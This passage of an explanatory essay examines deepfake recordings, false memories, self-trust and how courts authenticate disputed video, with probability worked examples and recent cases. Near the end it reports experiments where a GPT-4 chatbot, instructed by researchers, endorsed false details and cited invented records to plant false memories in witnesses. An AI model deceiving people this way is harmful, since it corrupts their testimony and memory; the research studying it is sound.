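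George argues that knowing a sexual deepfake is fake does little to reduce the damage to a woman's reputation. The experiments on warnings give this some indirect support, although they measured beliefs about wrongdoing rather than the humiliation of being seen in such a video.

### Believed only against oneself

Rini and Cohen compare illocutionary harm with what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls testimonial injustice. This occurs when a listener gives a speaker's word too little weight because of prejudice against a group the speaker belongs to. In Fricker's view, it wrongs the speaker as a knower, in addition to any practical harm from not being believed.

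An employer who rejects an employee's honest denial commits this kind of injustice if prejudice makes the employer less willing to believe that employee than another who said the same thing. If the employer rejects the denial only because a fake video is convincing, that is a mistake but not this kind of injustice.

Prejudice of this kind may affect how people judge confessions. Ewanation and Maeder cite an experiment in which mock jurors watched a video of a suspect whose ethnicity was unclear. Jurors told he was Arab American rated his confession as more voluntary, and convicted him more often, than those told he was White. But in Ewanation and Maeder's own experiment, the defendant's race had no significant overall effect on verdicts.

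The philosopher Jennifer Lackey extends the concept of testimonial injustice to false confessions. Fricker focuses mainly on speakers who get too little credibility, whereas a suspect who confesses under pressure or deception gets too much. If the suspect later withdraws the confession, people give the withdrawal too little credibility, even though the suspect may now be speaking freely. The defendant in the murder transcript was in this position if he was innocent. Most jurors convicted him of something, even though he testified about how police had obtained the confession.

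A deepfake confession shows a person making a damaging statement they never made. Viewers who believe it mistake the fabricated words for the person's own and trust them over what the person really said.

### Genuine recordings dismissed as fake

Once people know that recordings can be fabricated, a guilty person can try to escape blame by calling a genuine one fake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend.

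In survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, Kaylyn Schiff and colleagues found that politicians kept more support after a scandal if they falsely dismissed the story as misinformation. The tactic worked against written reports but largely failed against video. But when Clark and Lewandowsky falsely labelled the video of the genuine bribery confession a deepfake, the share of viewers who relied on it fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. The same false label made little difference to how many relied on the influencer's genuine confession. Participants may have taken the label for a social media platform's warning, which is probably more persuasive than a denial from the person accused.

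Falsely claiming that a recording is fake has had little success in court so far. *Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence*, by Jenkins, Lamers James and Hausknecht, found only a few attempts, all unsuccessful, including one in the trial of Guy Reffitt, who took part in the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Such claims can also hurt people who aren't in the recording. Jenkins and colleagues mention Raffaella Spone, who was falsely accused of making deepfakes of her daughter's cheerleading teammates.

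Making people generally more suspicious would not solve the problem, because suspicion doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. After Jenkins and colleagues gave participants feedback on how well they had spotted deepfakes, they were more inclined to think later videos were fake, but no better at telling which ones were.

The general warning in Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment had a similar effect. It lowered viewers' ratings of Carter's guilt for both the fake and the genuine confession, though it did not make them significantly more likely to think that the video they saw was a deepfake. The share relying on the fake fell by 24 percentage points, and the share relying on the genuine one by about 8. The warning would be worthwhile if that difference were real, but the groups had only about 40 people each, and there was no clear statistical evidence that warnings affected the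 two videos differently. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general warnings because they may make people cynical about all video.

More suspicion would have helped Eric Eiswert, the principal whose community believed a fake recording of him, but it would hurt someone who needs others to believe their real footage of a threat or assault. How many people it helps or hurts depends partly on how common fakes are. If 10 out of 100 disputed videos were fake, and viewers were as accurate as the reviewers of crisis footage, they would reject about six of the fakes and about 21 of the 90 genuine videos, so more than three-quarters of the videos they rejected would be genuine.

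Jurors may not yet be that suspicious. In September 2023, the research project that Jenkins and colleagues belong to staged a mock trial with a genuine video of an airstrike in Yemen. The jurors generally accepted an expert's view that the video was authentic. Deepfakes were not among their main concerns, and they were more troubled that the person who made the video was not available to testify.

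## How far to trust one's own memory against a recording

Unlike a juror or an employer, the person shown in a disputed recording can compare it with their own memory. Either can be false, so when they conflict, the person has to decide how much weight to give each. Probability can help with this, but nobody knows the true figures for a real case, so the figures below are only illustrative.

Suppose a colleague shows an office worker a video in which she takes money from a charity box at a party last month. She has no memory of it. Leaving aside her memory and the video, the chance that she took the money is 2%. The chance that she would now have no memory of taking it is 20% if she did and 99% if she didn't, because a few innocent people would have a vague impression of having done it. If she took the money, there is a 50% chance that a video like this would exist.

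Among a million people in the worker's position, 20,000 would have taken the money. Of these, 4,000 remember nothing, and 2,000 of those appear in a video. Of the 980,000 who didn't take it, 970,200 remember nothing. If a false video exists for one innocent person in 10,000, about 97 of them face one. The guilty then make up 2,000 of the 2,097 people who don't remember the act but appear in a video of it, so the worker should be about 95% sure that she did it. If a false video exists for one innocent person in 100, about 9,700 face one, and she should be only about 17% sure.

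The same calculation is shorter in odds, meaning the chance that she did it divided by the chance that she didn't:

(0.02 ÷ 0.98) × (0.20 ÷ 0.99) × (0.50 ÷ chance of a false video)

Her lack of memory divides the odds that the event happened by about five. The video multiplies those odds by 5,000 if false videos are very rare, but only by 50 if a false video would exist 1 time in 100. The odds are even when a false video would exist about 1 time in 485.

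The philosopher Don Fallis applied this way of thinking to deepfakes. Harris (2024) explains in *AI or Your Lying Eyes* that, on Fallis's account, a video carries information about an event if the video is more likely to exist when the event happened than when it didn't. Cavedon-Taylor's survey *Deepfakes* describes Fallis's comparison with coral snakes, whose stripes become a less reliable sign of venom as harmless lookalikes multiply. Genuine videos also become weaker evidence. Even if the worker did take the money and the video is real, she should be only 17% sure that she took it when false videos would exist one time in 100.

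The chance of a false video is the chance that a video of this person doing this particular thing would exist if she hadn't done it, not the share of all videos that are fake. That chance may be high even if fakes are rare overall, when the person with the clip dislikes her and has the right app. The chance that someone would have filmed a real theft also matters. If it were 10% instead of 50%, the worker's 95% would fall to 80%.

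### Counting the same video twice

The worker might watch the clip several times and, a week later, be able to picture her hand in the box. If she takes this image for a memory, she may treat it as a second piece of evidence for what the video shows.

Suppose she thinks that such an image would come to mind 80% of the time if she had taken the money, and 1% of the time if she hadn't. Suppose also that she has forgotten that she remembered nothing before she saw the clip. With false videos at one time in 100, the odds are now:

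(0.02 ÷ 0.98) × (0.50 ÷ 0.01) × (0.80 ÷ 0.01) ≈ 82

She is about 99% sure, although the evidence supports only 17%. Forgetting that she earlier drew a blank raises the figure from 17% to 51%, and counting the image as a recollection raises it to about 99%.

She uses the wrong figure for innocent people. A mental image of taking the money might be rare among innocent people who have never seen a video of it, but watching one makes such an image much more likely. In the experiment with copied actions, doctored clips sharply raised people's memory ratings for the fake actions. If 90% of guilty viewers and 60% of innocent ones would form an image after watching, the image should raise her estimate only from 17% to 24%.

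Other people will also count the same evidence twice if she tells them she remembers taking the money without adding that she remembered nothing until she saw the video.

### When not remembering is good evidence

A lack of memory is good evidence against an accusation only if the person would probably have remembered the act. The table uses the figures from the example but varies the chance that the worker would remember nothing if she had taken the money.

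| Chance of no memory if she did it | Sure before the video | Sure after it, if false videos exist 1 time in 10,000 | Sure after it, if false videos exist 1 time in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02% | 51% | 1% |
| 20% | 0.4% | 95% | 17% |
| 90% | 1.8% | 99% | 48% |

The top row might apply to a violent attack that the person supposedly committed yesterday while sober. Even a video of a kind that is almost never false should then leave them undecided. The bottom row might apply to a stray keystroke or a remark late in a drunken evening, where having no memory of it is hardly evidence that it didn't happen.

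*Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (Habgood-Coote, 2023) describes the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's work on a similar kind of reasoning about news. Someone who hears a startling rumour may think, "If that were true, I would have heard about it by now." This is a good argument if newspapers and acquaintances would have passed the news on quickly, but not if the person has been away from both. People can likewise check whether their memory was working at the time. If the worker clearly remembers the rest of the party, including standing near the charity box, then having no memory of the theft is stronger evidence against the recording than if she remembers little of the evening.

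An accuser can mislead someone about how far to trust their own memory against the evidence. Detectives suggested to Michael Crowe that he had killed his sister and forgotten it, which gave him a reason to think that he might well remember nothing even if he were guilty. They also claimed to be absolutely sure of the evidence, which made a mistake seem almost impossible. Neither claim had any support, but a boy who accepted both would have found it reasonable to doubt his innocence.

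### Recordings as a check on testimony

*Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (Rini, 2020) argues that recordings support the everyday practice of believing what other people say. They can correct false statements. In 2018, for example, a reporter accused Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, of sexually harassing her. He denied it, and she released an audio recording. Fukuda said he couldn't tell whether the voice was his, because he only heard it from inside his body, but he soon had to resign.

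Rini thinks recordings matter even more for giving people a reason to describe events honestly and carefully, since they know someone may have recorded what happened. She calls the two functions together an epistemic backstop, a check on testimony.

In Rini's view, a recording works more like seeing an event than like hearing about it. She once saw a painting in Berlin of a Greek temple in Sicily that she had visited, and felt that something was wrong. A photograph later showed that the artist had painted the temple from an impossible angle, so she trusted her memory over the painting. A painting is only as reliable as the painter, and Rini fears that deepfakes will make the same true of recordings. She predicts a series of "backstop crises", public disputes over whether a recording is genuine. After these, she expects people to doubt all recordings and have less reason to tell the truth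 about events that someone may have filmed.

Habgood-Coote replies that people never relied on the camera alone. When someone trusts a thermometer, they also rely on the people who designed and maintained it. When they trust a news photograph, they rely on photographers and editors who follow rules against deception and punish those who break them. Deepfakes break these rules, as do misleading edits and old footage with a false caption. On this view, deepfakes make recordings less reliable without changing the kind of knowledge that recordings provide.

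Habgood-Coote also points out that photography has survived many fakes. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who sold photographs of supposed ghosts, a New York newspaper asked who could still trust a photograph. Two years later, Eugène Appert photographed actors in staged scenes of atrocities by the Paris Commune and replaced their heads with those of real Communards. In the 1920s, the *New York Evening Graphic* illustrated scandals with composite pictures. Habgood-Coote draws on the historian Andie Tucher, who found that trust in news photographs came partly from a change in professional standards. Journalists had once used "fake" as a neutral word for a technique, but by the late 1890s it had become an insult.

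The worked example supports Habgood-Coote's claim that the change is one of degree, since the chance of a false video was never zero. But a change of degree can still be drastic, as when that chance rises from one in 10,000 to one in 100 and the worker's reasonable confidence falls from 95% to 17%. Habgood-Coote's reassurance that most deepfakes are crude and hard to make is also out of date, given how often viewers misjudged clips in the recent detection tests.

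The general collapse of trust in recordings that Rini considers possible has not yet happened in court, where the few known attempts to dismiss genuine recordings as deepfakes have failed. According to Cavedon-Taylor, the philosophers Paloma Atencia-Linares and Marc Artiga doubt that fakes could take over completely, because if they became too common, people would ignore videos and forgers would gain nothing by making them. That may protect trust in recordings in the long run, but it doesn't help someone who faces a convincing fake before people have learned to be suspicious.

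Neither theory offers much protection in private life. Rini limits her claim mainly to public events, because most people don't expect anyone to record what they say at home. Habgood-Coote's main example of successful rules comes from journalism, but no editor has checked a clip on a colleague's phone. His account does suggest that the office worker should ask who filmed the party, who has had the file since then, and whether any of them had a reason to change it. The answers would give her a better estimate of the chance that the video is fake than watching it again would.

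She could also run the clip through detection software, but Harris warns that this creates a new conflict. The software may respond to signs that no human can see, so someone who has already trusted a video over her memory must now trust a program she can't check over what she sees. An outdated program can also make a newer fake seem genuine. Harris accepts that a warning from the software could be a good reason to look more closely, even for someone who wouldn't simply defer to it. How much the result should change her mind depends on the program's error rates, and a result from a program that performs at chance should not change it at all.

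### Many altered recordings of one life

A second recording used to be strong support for the first. In 2016, a reporter said that Donald Trump's campaign manager, Corey Lewandowski, had grabbed her arm, and the campaign replied that no camera had captured it. Journalists then found two videos showing the grab from different angles. Rini points out that the videos were convincing partly because nobody could have faked them so quickly.

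A colleague who could fake one clip of the theft could probably fake another, in which case a second clip adds almost nothing. If the office worker saw a second clip and treated it as independent of the first, her confidence would rise from 17% to 91%, but she would be double counting, as she would if she treated a video and a false memory as independent.

Rini and Cohen imagine an abuser exploiting the effect on a large scale, which they call panoptic gaslighting. The abuser alters many recordings of one person's life, for example by posting changed videos of last night's party or last week's dinner. No single change is striking, but the victim keeps noticing that the videos differ from what they remember. Eventually they doubt their memory in general, not just their memory of a few evenings.

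Rini and Cohen argue that if fabricated recordings made a victim doubt all their memories, the damage would go beyond their knowledge of particular events. On some theories of personal identity, people remain the same person over time because they can remember their earlier experiences, so the victim would lose that connection with their past. They would also find it harder to resist criticism, because they could no longer rely on their own account of what they had done.

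The three experiments that Rini and Cohen rely on support the first step of this argument better than the last. One is Nash and Wade's gambling quiz. In another, people saw faked photographs of themselves with items such as broken pencils, and became more likely to remember breaking them. In the third, people chose their favourite brands and later saw photographs that researchers had edited to show them with different brands. Many then said that the brands in the photographs were their favourites.

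These experiments show that a false image can change what people believe about a particular act or choice, but they don't show that a series of false images makes people distrust memories unrelated to the images. In the copied-actions experiment, participants' belief in their genuine actions fell slightly after the debriefing, which is at most a hint of this wider distrust.

In this scenario, the victim starts to doubt their memory only if they notice that the recordings conflict with it, but most people in the memory-blindness experiments missed the changes to their own answers. A victim of many small edits might therefore misremember last week's dinner while fully trusting their memory. That would still be harmful, but it is nearly the opposite of the self-doubt that Rini and Cohen describe. Larger edits would conflict more with the victim's memory, but they would also give the victim more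 reason to suspect the recordings and more details to check with other guests.

The best evidence that people can lose trust in their memory comes from interrogations such as Peter Reilly's. But Reilly was a teenager whom police pressured for hours, and his case suggests that isolation and authority may matter more than the number of false recordings. Rini and Cohen rightly call panoptic gaslighting the most speculative of the harms they discuss. Nobody appears to have tested whether repeated exposure to altered recordings reduces people's trust in their memory as a whole.

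### When self-doubt is reasonable

The word "gaslighting" comes from the play *Gas Light* and its 1944 film version. In the film, Gregory wants his wife, Paula, to believe she is going mad so that he can search the house for jewels. He moves objects and accuses her of taking them. When she can't remember taking them, he treats this as further proof that her memory is failing.

Philosophers disagree about how gaslighting works. Kate Abramson argues that gaslighters mainly issue demands and back them with emotional threats, such as the loss of a relationship. Spear (2019), in *Epistemic dimensions of gaslighting*, replies that evidence and trust are essential too. In the film *Gaslight*, Paula changes her mind because she thinks Gregory is a reliable judge and because he has given her fabricated evidence against herself.

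Spear compares Paula's position to peer disagreement, in which two people who seem equally well informed and capable reach different conclusions. Some philosophers think both should become less confident, while others think they may remain as confident as before. Paula's case is harder because she and Gregory disagree about whether her mind is reliable, and she has to use that mind to decide.

Spear argues that people are entitled to trust their own faculties without first proving them reliable, since any proof would have to rely on those faculties. But if doctors diagnose early Alzheimer's disease, and friends can point to particular recent mistakes, it would be arrogant to ignore them. He argues that people should give up trust in their judgement as a whole only because of evidence that it is faulty, never merely to avoid trouble or keep a relationship.

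This rule helps to separate compliance from internalisation. A student who would lose a fee by refusing to sign, or a suspect offered help instead of jail, has a practical reason to agree to an accusation, but that is not a reason to believe it. Spear's rule concerns global self-trust, and he leaves open whether someone might reasonably accept a friend's account of a party just to avoid an argument.

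Some kinds of mistake justify more self-doubt than others. Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *Gaslighting and Epistemic Competence*, points out that a good mathematician sometimes makes an error in a long calculation, so one error is poor evidence of incompetence. Mistaking a blue vase for a yellow one in good light is stronger evidence, because healthy eyesight almost never fails in that way.

Kirk-Giannini used to hold that gaslighting must attack a basic ability. Hill (2024), in *Gaslighting and Peer Disagreement*, offered a counterexample in which a philosopher's colleagues dismiss her evidence of discrimination by telling her that women can't do advanced statistics. Kirk-Giannini now accepts that this is gaslighting, and says the test is whether the claim, if true, would be good evidence that the person lacks the ability in question. Telling her only that she had made a mistake in her statistics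 would be a much weaker challenge.

Rini and Cohen's example of a single fake fits the same distinction. A friend plays you a video, supposedly from a year ago, in which you are tipsy in a pub and say terrible things about another friend. You don't remember it, but most people forget many remarks from such evenings. Even if the video is real, you have learned only that you forgot one conversation, which is no reason to distrust your memory in general. Forgetting a killing would be much stronger evidence that something was wrong with your mind. A long series of small lapses could also justify serious doubt, so many altered recordings might do more harm than one. But they would justify that doubt only if you had good reason to think they were genuine.

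Kirk-Giannini describes a dilemma in which the victim must either trust the other person and doubt themselves, or conclude that the other person is unreliable or even malicious and live with the consequences. Fabricated recordings can make this choice easier. A friend who shows the victim a video may be honest but have been fooled by someone else, so the victim can doubt the recording without accusing the friend.

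A skilled forger can still produce evidence that makes self-doubt reasonable. Spear concedes that Paula might have good grounds for distrusting herself on everything she knows. He suggests a possible way out, based on the philosopher Robert Pasnau's argument that self-trust is valuable in itself. If Pasnau is right, people may sometimes keep their own view even when an impartial observer would give equal weight to the other side. That would help an innocent person resist a forgery, but it would equally help someone who really had forgotten what they did resist genuine evidence. Spear gives no precise limit on how much contrary evidence a person may resist.

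People can also be too quick to reject a recording. Munch-Jurisic warns in *Are you gaslighting me?* that someone who has suffered repeated gaslighting may come to see any challenge as another attempt at it. Discovering one fake is a good reason to distrust other clips from the same person, but a much weaker reason to reject a recording from a stranger's security camera that the forger had no chance to alter.

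## How courts test a disputed recording

In American courts, the party presenting a recording must authenticate it by offering enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find that it is what the party claims. The judge doesn't have to decide whether the recording is genuine before the jury sees it. The jury then decides how much weight it deserves. Hruska (2026), in the Drake Law Review, describes the burden of authentication under Iowa's Rule 5.901 as "not high" and gives federal Rule 901 as the equivalent.

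A defendant named Talley asked the Iowa Court of Appeals to apply a stricter test from *United States v. McMillan*, a 1974 federal decision. The test's conditions for admitting a recording include a working device, a competent operator and no alterations. The judges answered that Iowa had declined to adopt the test as early as 1978, and that "the foundational bar is low".

A witness can often authenticate a recording with one sentence of testimony. *Appellant Reply Brief* (2025), from another Iowa case, cites a 1980 ruling that a person who saw an event can authenticate a film of it by testifying that it "accurately portrays" what happened. If nobody saw the event, a court may still admit the recording under the "silent witness" doctrine, based on evidence that a reliable process produced it.

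Chief Judge Tabor (2025), in *Court of Appeals Opinion*, describes a trial in which the judge used that doctrine to admit a police officer's body camera footage of a screen playing a shop's surveillance video. The video showed Terence Manning punching and kicking a man in the car park. According to the Iowa Supreme Court's later opinion, on FindLaw, prosecutors explained that the shop had sent a detective the wrong part of the original, and that the detective noticed too late to get the right part. Manning objected that the prosecution had not properly authenticated the video, but the jury saw it and convicted him.

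### When the witness has already watched the recording

A witness who says that a recording is accurate supports it only if they remember the events independently of the recording. If they watched it first, they may be comparing it with a memory it helped to create, and the jury may then count the same evidence twice.

In the first Warwick witness experiment, about half of those who watched a doctored clip signed a false statement that they had seen the cheating. This effect could weaken a witness's testimony that a recording is genuine. Suppose a witness would confirm a genuine recording 95% of the time and an altered one 5% of the time. Their confirmation would then multiply the odds that the recording is genuine by 19. If watching the altered recording first raises the 5% to 50%, it would multiply those odds by less than two.

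A witness who paid close attention should do better than the distracted Warwick participants. But if a forger changes only one detail, a witness who remembers the rest correctly can honestly call the whole film accurate. An accused person can make the same mistake. Many of the students who confessed after watching a doctored clip of themselves would presumably have called the footage accurate.

Rule 901 does not require a witness to describe the event before watching the recording. A lawyer can ask in cross-examination which came first, but the answer helps most if somebody wrote down the witness's first account. If that account included the disputed detail, the witness gives the recording real support, but if the detail appears only in later accounts, the witness may have learned it from the recording.

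### *State v. Amyda*: a witness who was asleep

The main witness in *State v. Amyda* had no memory of the event. Brown (2026), in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*, explains that she received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothing, her body and a distinctive tattoo on Max Amyda's hand. Police could not establish the video's digital history and never recovered the device that made it.

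Amyda argued that prosecutors needed a witness who had seen the abuse or could explain how the recording was made. He also relied on the best-evidence rule, which normally allows a copy unless there is a genuine question about whether the original is authentic. His lawyer pointed to well-known deepfakes but offered no evidence that anyone had altered this video. The trial court admitted the video, and the jury convicted Amyda of third-degree sexual abuse.

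The blog Iowa Appeals reports that the Iowa Supreme Court unanimously upheld the conviction on 9 October 2026, in an opinion by Justice Mansfield. The court held that distinctive features and surrounding circumstances can authenticate a recording without an eyewitness. It acknowledged the growing danger of convincing AI fabrications, but said that speculation about them did not raise a genuine question about this video.

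The woman's testimony was less circular than an eyewitness's can be, because she knew her own room and body before she saw the video and could not have learned from it what they looked like. But a forger who starts with genuine footage or good photographs can keep the room and the tattoo and invent the act. Her testimony therefore couldn't rule out a forgery, though it greatly narrowed the list of people who could have made one, because few would have had the images to work from.

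The missing device hurt both sides because prosecutors had no digital history to present and the defence had no original file to search for signs of editing. A defendant in Amyda's position must therefore find specific evidence of fabrication without the device most likely to contain it. But letting lawyers exclude a video just by mentioning that deepfakes exist would be worse. Any guilty defendant could do so, and the rules of evidence would guarantee the liar's dividend. The ruling is sensible about admission, but it doesn't establish that the same features would prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt without other evidence.

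### *State v. Horcasitas*: a fake that nobody hid

Nine days earlier, an Arizona court had ruled on a video that everyone knew was artificial. A jury had convicted Gabriel Horcasitas of manslaughter for fatally shooting Christopher Pelkey in a confrontation at a traffic light. At the sentencing hearing, Pelkey's family played a video that mixed genuine recordings of him with an AI-generated likeness. The likeness addressed Horcasitas and expressed forgiveness, using words that Pelkey's sister had imagined her brother saying.

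CBS News reports that Judge Todd Lang said he "loved that AI". He also remarked on what the video revealed about the family, who were angry and had asked for the maximum sentence. Brown (2026), in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*, writes that Lang called the presentation genuine and treated the forgiveness as coming from Pelkey's heart. Lang sentenced Horcasitas to 10.5 years for manslaughter.

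On appeal, the state and the family argued that the video clearly credited Pelkey's sister and was no different from other videos at such hearings, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026). The Arizona Court of Appeals disagreed. On 30 September 2026 it upheld the conviction but vacated the sentence and sent the case back for resentencing. It held that the genuine footage was acceptable but that the synthetic part was not reliable enough, even though the judge had been told it was artificial, because it presented the sister's words as Pelkey's own.

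Authentication would not have kept the video out of court, because it was exactly what the family said it was. The problem was that Pelkey himself seemed to be forgiving Horcasitas, and nobody can know whether he would have. If his sister had read the same words aloud as her view of what he would have wanted, the judge could have weighed them as her opinion.

The case resembles the experiments in which viewers accepted that a confession was a deepfake but still relied on it. It is weaker evidence for that effect than it looks, because family and friends had sent Lang nearly 50 letters with a similar message, which also gave him reason to think that Pelkey would have forgiven his killer. The appeals court found that Lang relied on the video and that this made the sentencing fundamentally unfair, but it could not determine exactly how the video affected the sentence.

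### Proving that a recording is fake

Courts have caught some fabrications. Mach (2026), in *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada’s rules*, describes *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a civil case that a California court dismissed in 2025 because it suspected the plaintiffs of submitting evidence that AI had created or altered. Flat voices and facial expressions in the videos helped alert the court. Emily Hazlett, a Canadian litigator, told Mach that better technology will remove such clues. She also warned that the small number of reported cases should not reassure anyone, because successful deepfakes go undetected.

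Prosecutors face a much higher standard if they charge someone with making a deepfake. In September 2026, in the state's first deepfake prosecution, a New Hampshire jury acquitted social media influencer Jaxen Cole on two felony counts of fraudulent use of deepfakes (Martin, *Jury finds internet personality not guilty on felony deepfake charges*). Sandle (*New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap*, 2026) presents the verdict as a sign of how hard it is to prove that AI generated something.

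The acquittal alone doesn't show that the jurors thought the material was genuine. New Hampshire's law also requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant acted knowingly and for a purpose such as harassing or defaming an identifiable person, and jurors who doubted any of these elements had to acquit.

### What detection tools and provenance records can establish

Detection software looks for traces that known generators leave behind, so newer fakes can get past it. Hany Farid, one of the researchers behind the voice-clone experiment, said that deepfakes now evade tools he created to spot them (Iowa Public Radio, *He's trained in spotting deepfakes*, 2026). A forger can also run a clip through a public detector and keep making new versions until one passes.

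Even a correct finding that AI altered a file may not settle the dispute. Phones use AI to sharpen genuine photographs, so an expert has to say which part of the picture changed and whether that part matters. A clip made without AI can also mislead through an ordinary cut or a false date.

A provenance record is information kept with a file that shows where the file came from and how it was changed, so using it doesn't depend on spotting mistakes in the image. The simplest kind is metadata, such as the time and the type of camera. Hruska cites a legal article that calls metadata the "gold standard" for authenticating social media evidence. But anyone with basic software can edit ordinary metadata, and many platforms strip it from uploaded files.

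Newer records, such as the Content Credentials that some cameras and editing programs attach, include a digital signature. The camera or program calculates a short code from the file's contents and signs it with a secret key. If anyone later changes the file, the code no longer matches. A valid signature is therefore strong evidence that nobody has changed the file since a device or program with that key signed it.

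A camera's signed record is not evidence that the scene it filmed was real. A signed copy of the body-camera footage in Manning's case would have shown that an officer filmed a screen, but not whether the surveillance video playing on it was genuine. The signing device can also fail. In 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for one of its cameras after a user found a way to make it sign a picture it had not taken. Since most cameras still attach no signed record, the absence of one is almost no evidence that a video is fake.

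Mach reports that the Canada Evidence Act presumes an electronic record to be authentic if the system that stored it was working properly. A forged video can meet this standard, because a working phone stores it as accurately as a real one. Kelly Friedman, a litigator who specialises in electronic evidence, told Mach that many deepfakes can meet it easily.

### New rules or existing procedure

US federal rule-makers have considered two changes to the rules of evidence, and neither is in force. The first, proposed Rule 707, covers evidence that is openly machine-generated, such as a program's estimate of how fast a car was going. If a party presented such output without an expert witness, the judge would have to apply the reliability test for expert testimony, examining the data, the method and how well the method was applied to the case. The federal judiciary published the proposal in August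 2025 and took public comments until February 2026. Under the normal timetable, it could not take effect before December 2027.

A second draft, Rule 901(c), would cover a deepfake that someone passes off as an ordinary recording, which Rule 707 would not. A party who called an item an AI fabrication would first have to present enough evidence to support such a finding. The other side would then have to persuade the judge that the item was more likely than not authentic, which is harder than showing that a reasonable juror could think so. In 2025 the advisory committee on evidence rules decided not to publish this draft, and kept it in reserve in case deepfakes became a bigger problem in court.

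Rule 901(c) would probably not have helped Amyda, whose lawyer had only general examples of deepfakes. It might help a defendant who can prove they were elsewhere, or that their accuser had tried to make a similar video. A sworn denial might also be enough to trigger the stricter test, but a defendant who gives one on the witness stand faces cross-examination.

In *Deepest Fakes*, Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026) doubt that courts need much new law, even for "deepest fakes", which would cost nothing to make and match genuine recordings in every respect. They criticise earlier proposals for assuming that experts will always find some flaw in a fabrication. They argue that courts have long handled evidence that is easy to fake, including spoken testimony, paintings and early photographs, by having each side challenge the other's evidence and give jurors the context they need to judge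 it. They expect jurors to become shrewder about recordings as they learn not to trust them automatically.

This argument relies on context rather than the look of the video, so experiments in which people fail to spot deepfakes don't refute it. Jurors in Amyda's trial could consider who had access to the woman's bedroom and who had a reason to forge the clip. A perfect fake would also make Rule 901(c) harder to use, because a party who couldn't find a flaw in the file would need the same kind of context to trigger the stricter test.

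Cross-examination is good at exposing liars who contradict themselves or have a motive to deceive. It works less well when a fabrication has changed what a witness remembers. A witness who sincerely remembers something they only saw on a screen is not lying, and may be consistent and confident. Past trials involving forged photographs offer little reassurance, because nobody could measure how the forgeries had affected the witnesses.

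Context also takes money and time to collect. A defendant who can't afford an investigator may never learn that a rival had the photographs and software needed to fake the recording. Most criminal convictions in the United States come from guilty pleas, so in most cases no jury hears the challenge. A suspect who believes a fabricated video, or expects a jury to believe it, may plead guilty before anyone has asked where it came from.

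Neither federal proposal requires a witness's account to be recorded before the witness sees any footage. Such a requirement would cost little and would preserve an account that even a perfect fake could not have influenced. The court would still need other evidence to determine whether the footage was genuine.

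## AI systems that question people and weigh evidence

Leading questions can distort a witness's account before anyone shows them a recording. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, tested what happens when a chatbot asks the questions. They recruited 200 adults online and showed them a silent security video of an armed robbery at a store. After a short game of Pac-Man, one group of 50 was not interviewed, while the other three groups answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One was about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.

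One group read the questions on an online form. A second group got them from a chatbot that followed a script. The last group got them from a chatbot that used OpenAI's GPT-4 model to comment on the answers. The researchers told both chatbot groups that they were talking to an AI police chatbot, and they instructed GPT-4 to endorse the false details. When one participant agreed that there was a camera, the chatbot called the answer correct and added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle. When another doubted that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this did not match "the records we have", and the participant later reported seeing a tattoo.

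The table gives the average share of the five false details that participants accepted in a memory test, on the same day and a week later.

| Interview before the test | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

On the first day, the GPT-4 chatbot misled people significantly more than the form or the scripted chatbot, which did not differ significantly from each other. The chat format therefore seems to matter less than the GPT-4 chatbot's comments, which repeated the false details, elaborated on them and sometimes backed them with invented records. A human interviewer might do as much damage by saying the same things. Chan and colleagues showed what a chatbot can do when instructed to mislead, but they did not include a human interviewer, so their experiment does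 not show that chatbots are worse interviewers than people.

The gap in false memories between the GPT-4 chatbot and the form shrank from about 15 percentage points to 8 within a week, because people who had filled in the form accepted more false details than they had at first. People who had no interview also accepted more. The first memory test may have contributed to both increases, since it asked everyone about the false details. The researchers counted any answer on the "yes" side of a seven-point scale as a false memory, so they couldn't distinguish people who pictured a tattoo from people who simply trusted the chatbot.

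Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) tried a subtler method in *Slip Through the Chat*, using a chatbot that mixed small falsehoods with true statements. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*. The 180 participants each read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. Two groups of 36 then read an AI-written summary, honest for one group and misleading for the other. Two more groups discussed the article with an honest or a misleading chatbot, and a fifth did neither. Everyone then answered 15 questions about whether particular points had appeared in the article, and five of the questions were about the false information.

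People who had talked to the misleading chatbot accepted the most false points and recognised the fewest true ones. Comparison with the honest chatbot group suggests that the falsehoods did the harm, not the conversation itself. The effect of the misleading summary is less clear. The researchers' abstract states that it increased false memories, but Hedrih reports that the increase was not statistically significant. With 36 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

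Both experiments concerned a stranger's crime or a news article. To test whether a chatbot can persuade people that they did something themselves, researchers would need a different design, such as the gambling quiz with a chatbot as the accuser.

AI interviewers may also have advantages. *Academic article on AI and child witness interviewing* (2026), from the Helsinki crime-research institute HEUNI, describes two experiments in which language models or people interviewed children about a staged event. In the first, children gave the AI interviewer more detailed answers and rated both kinds of interviewer similarly. More detailed answers aren't necessarily more accurate, but this result is a reason not to assume that every AI interviewer has the same effects as a chatbot built to mislead.

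### The Airbnb damage claim

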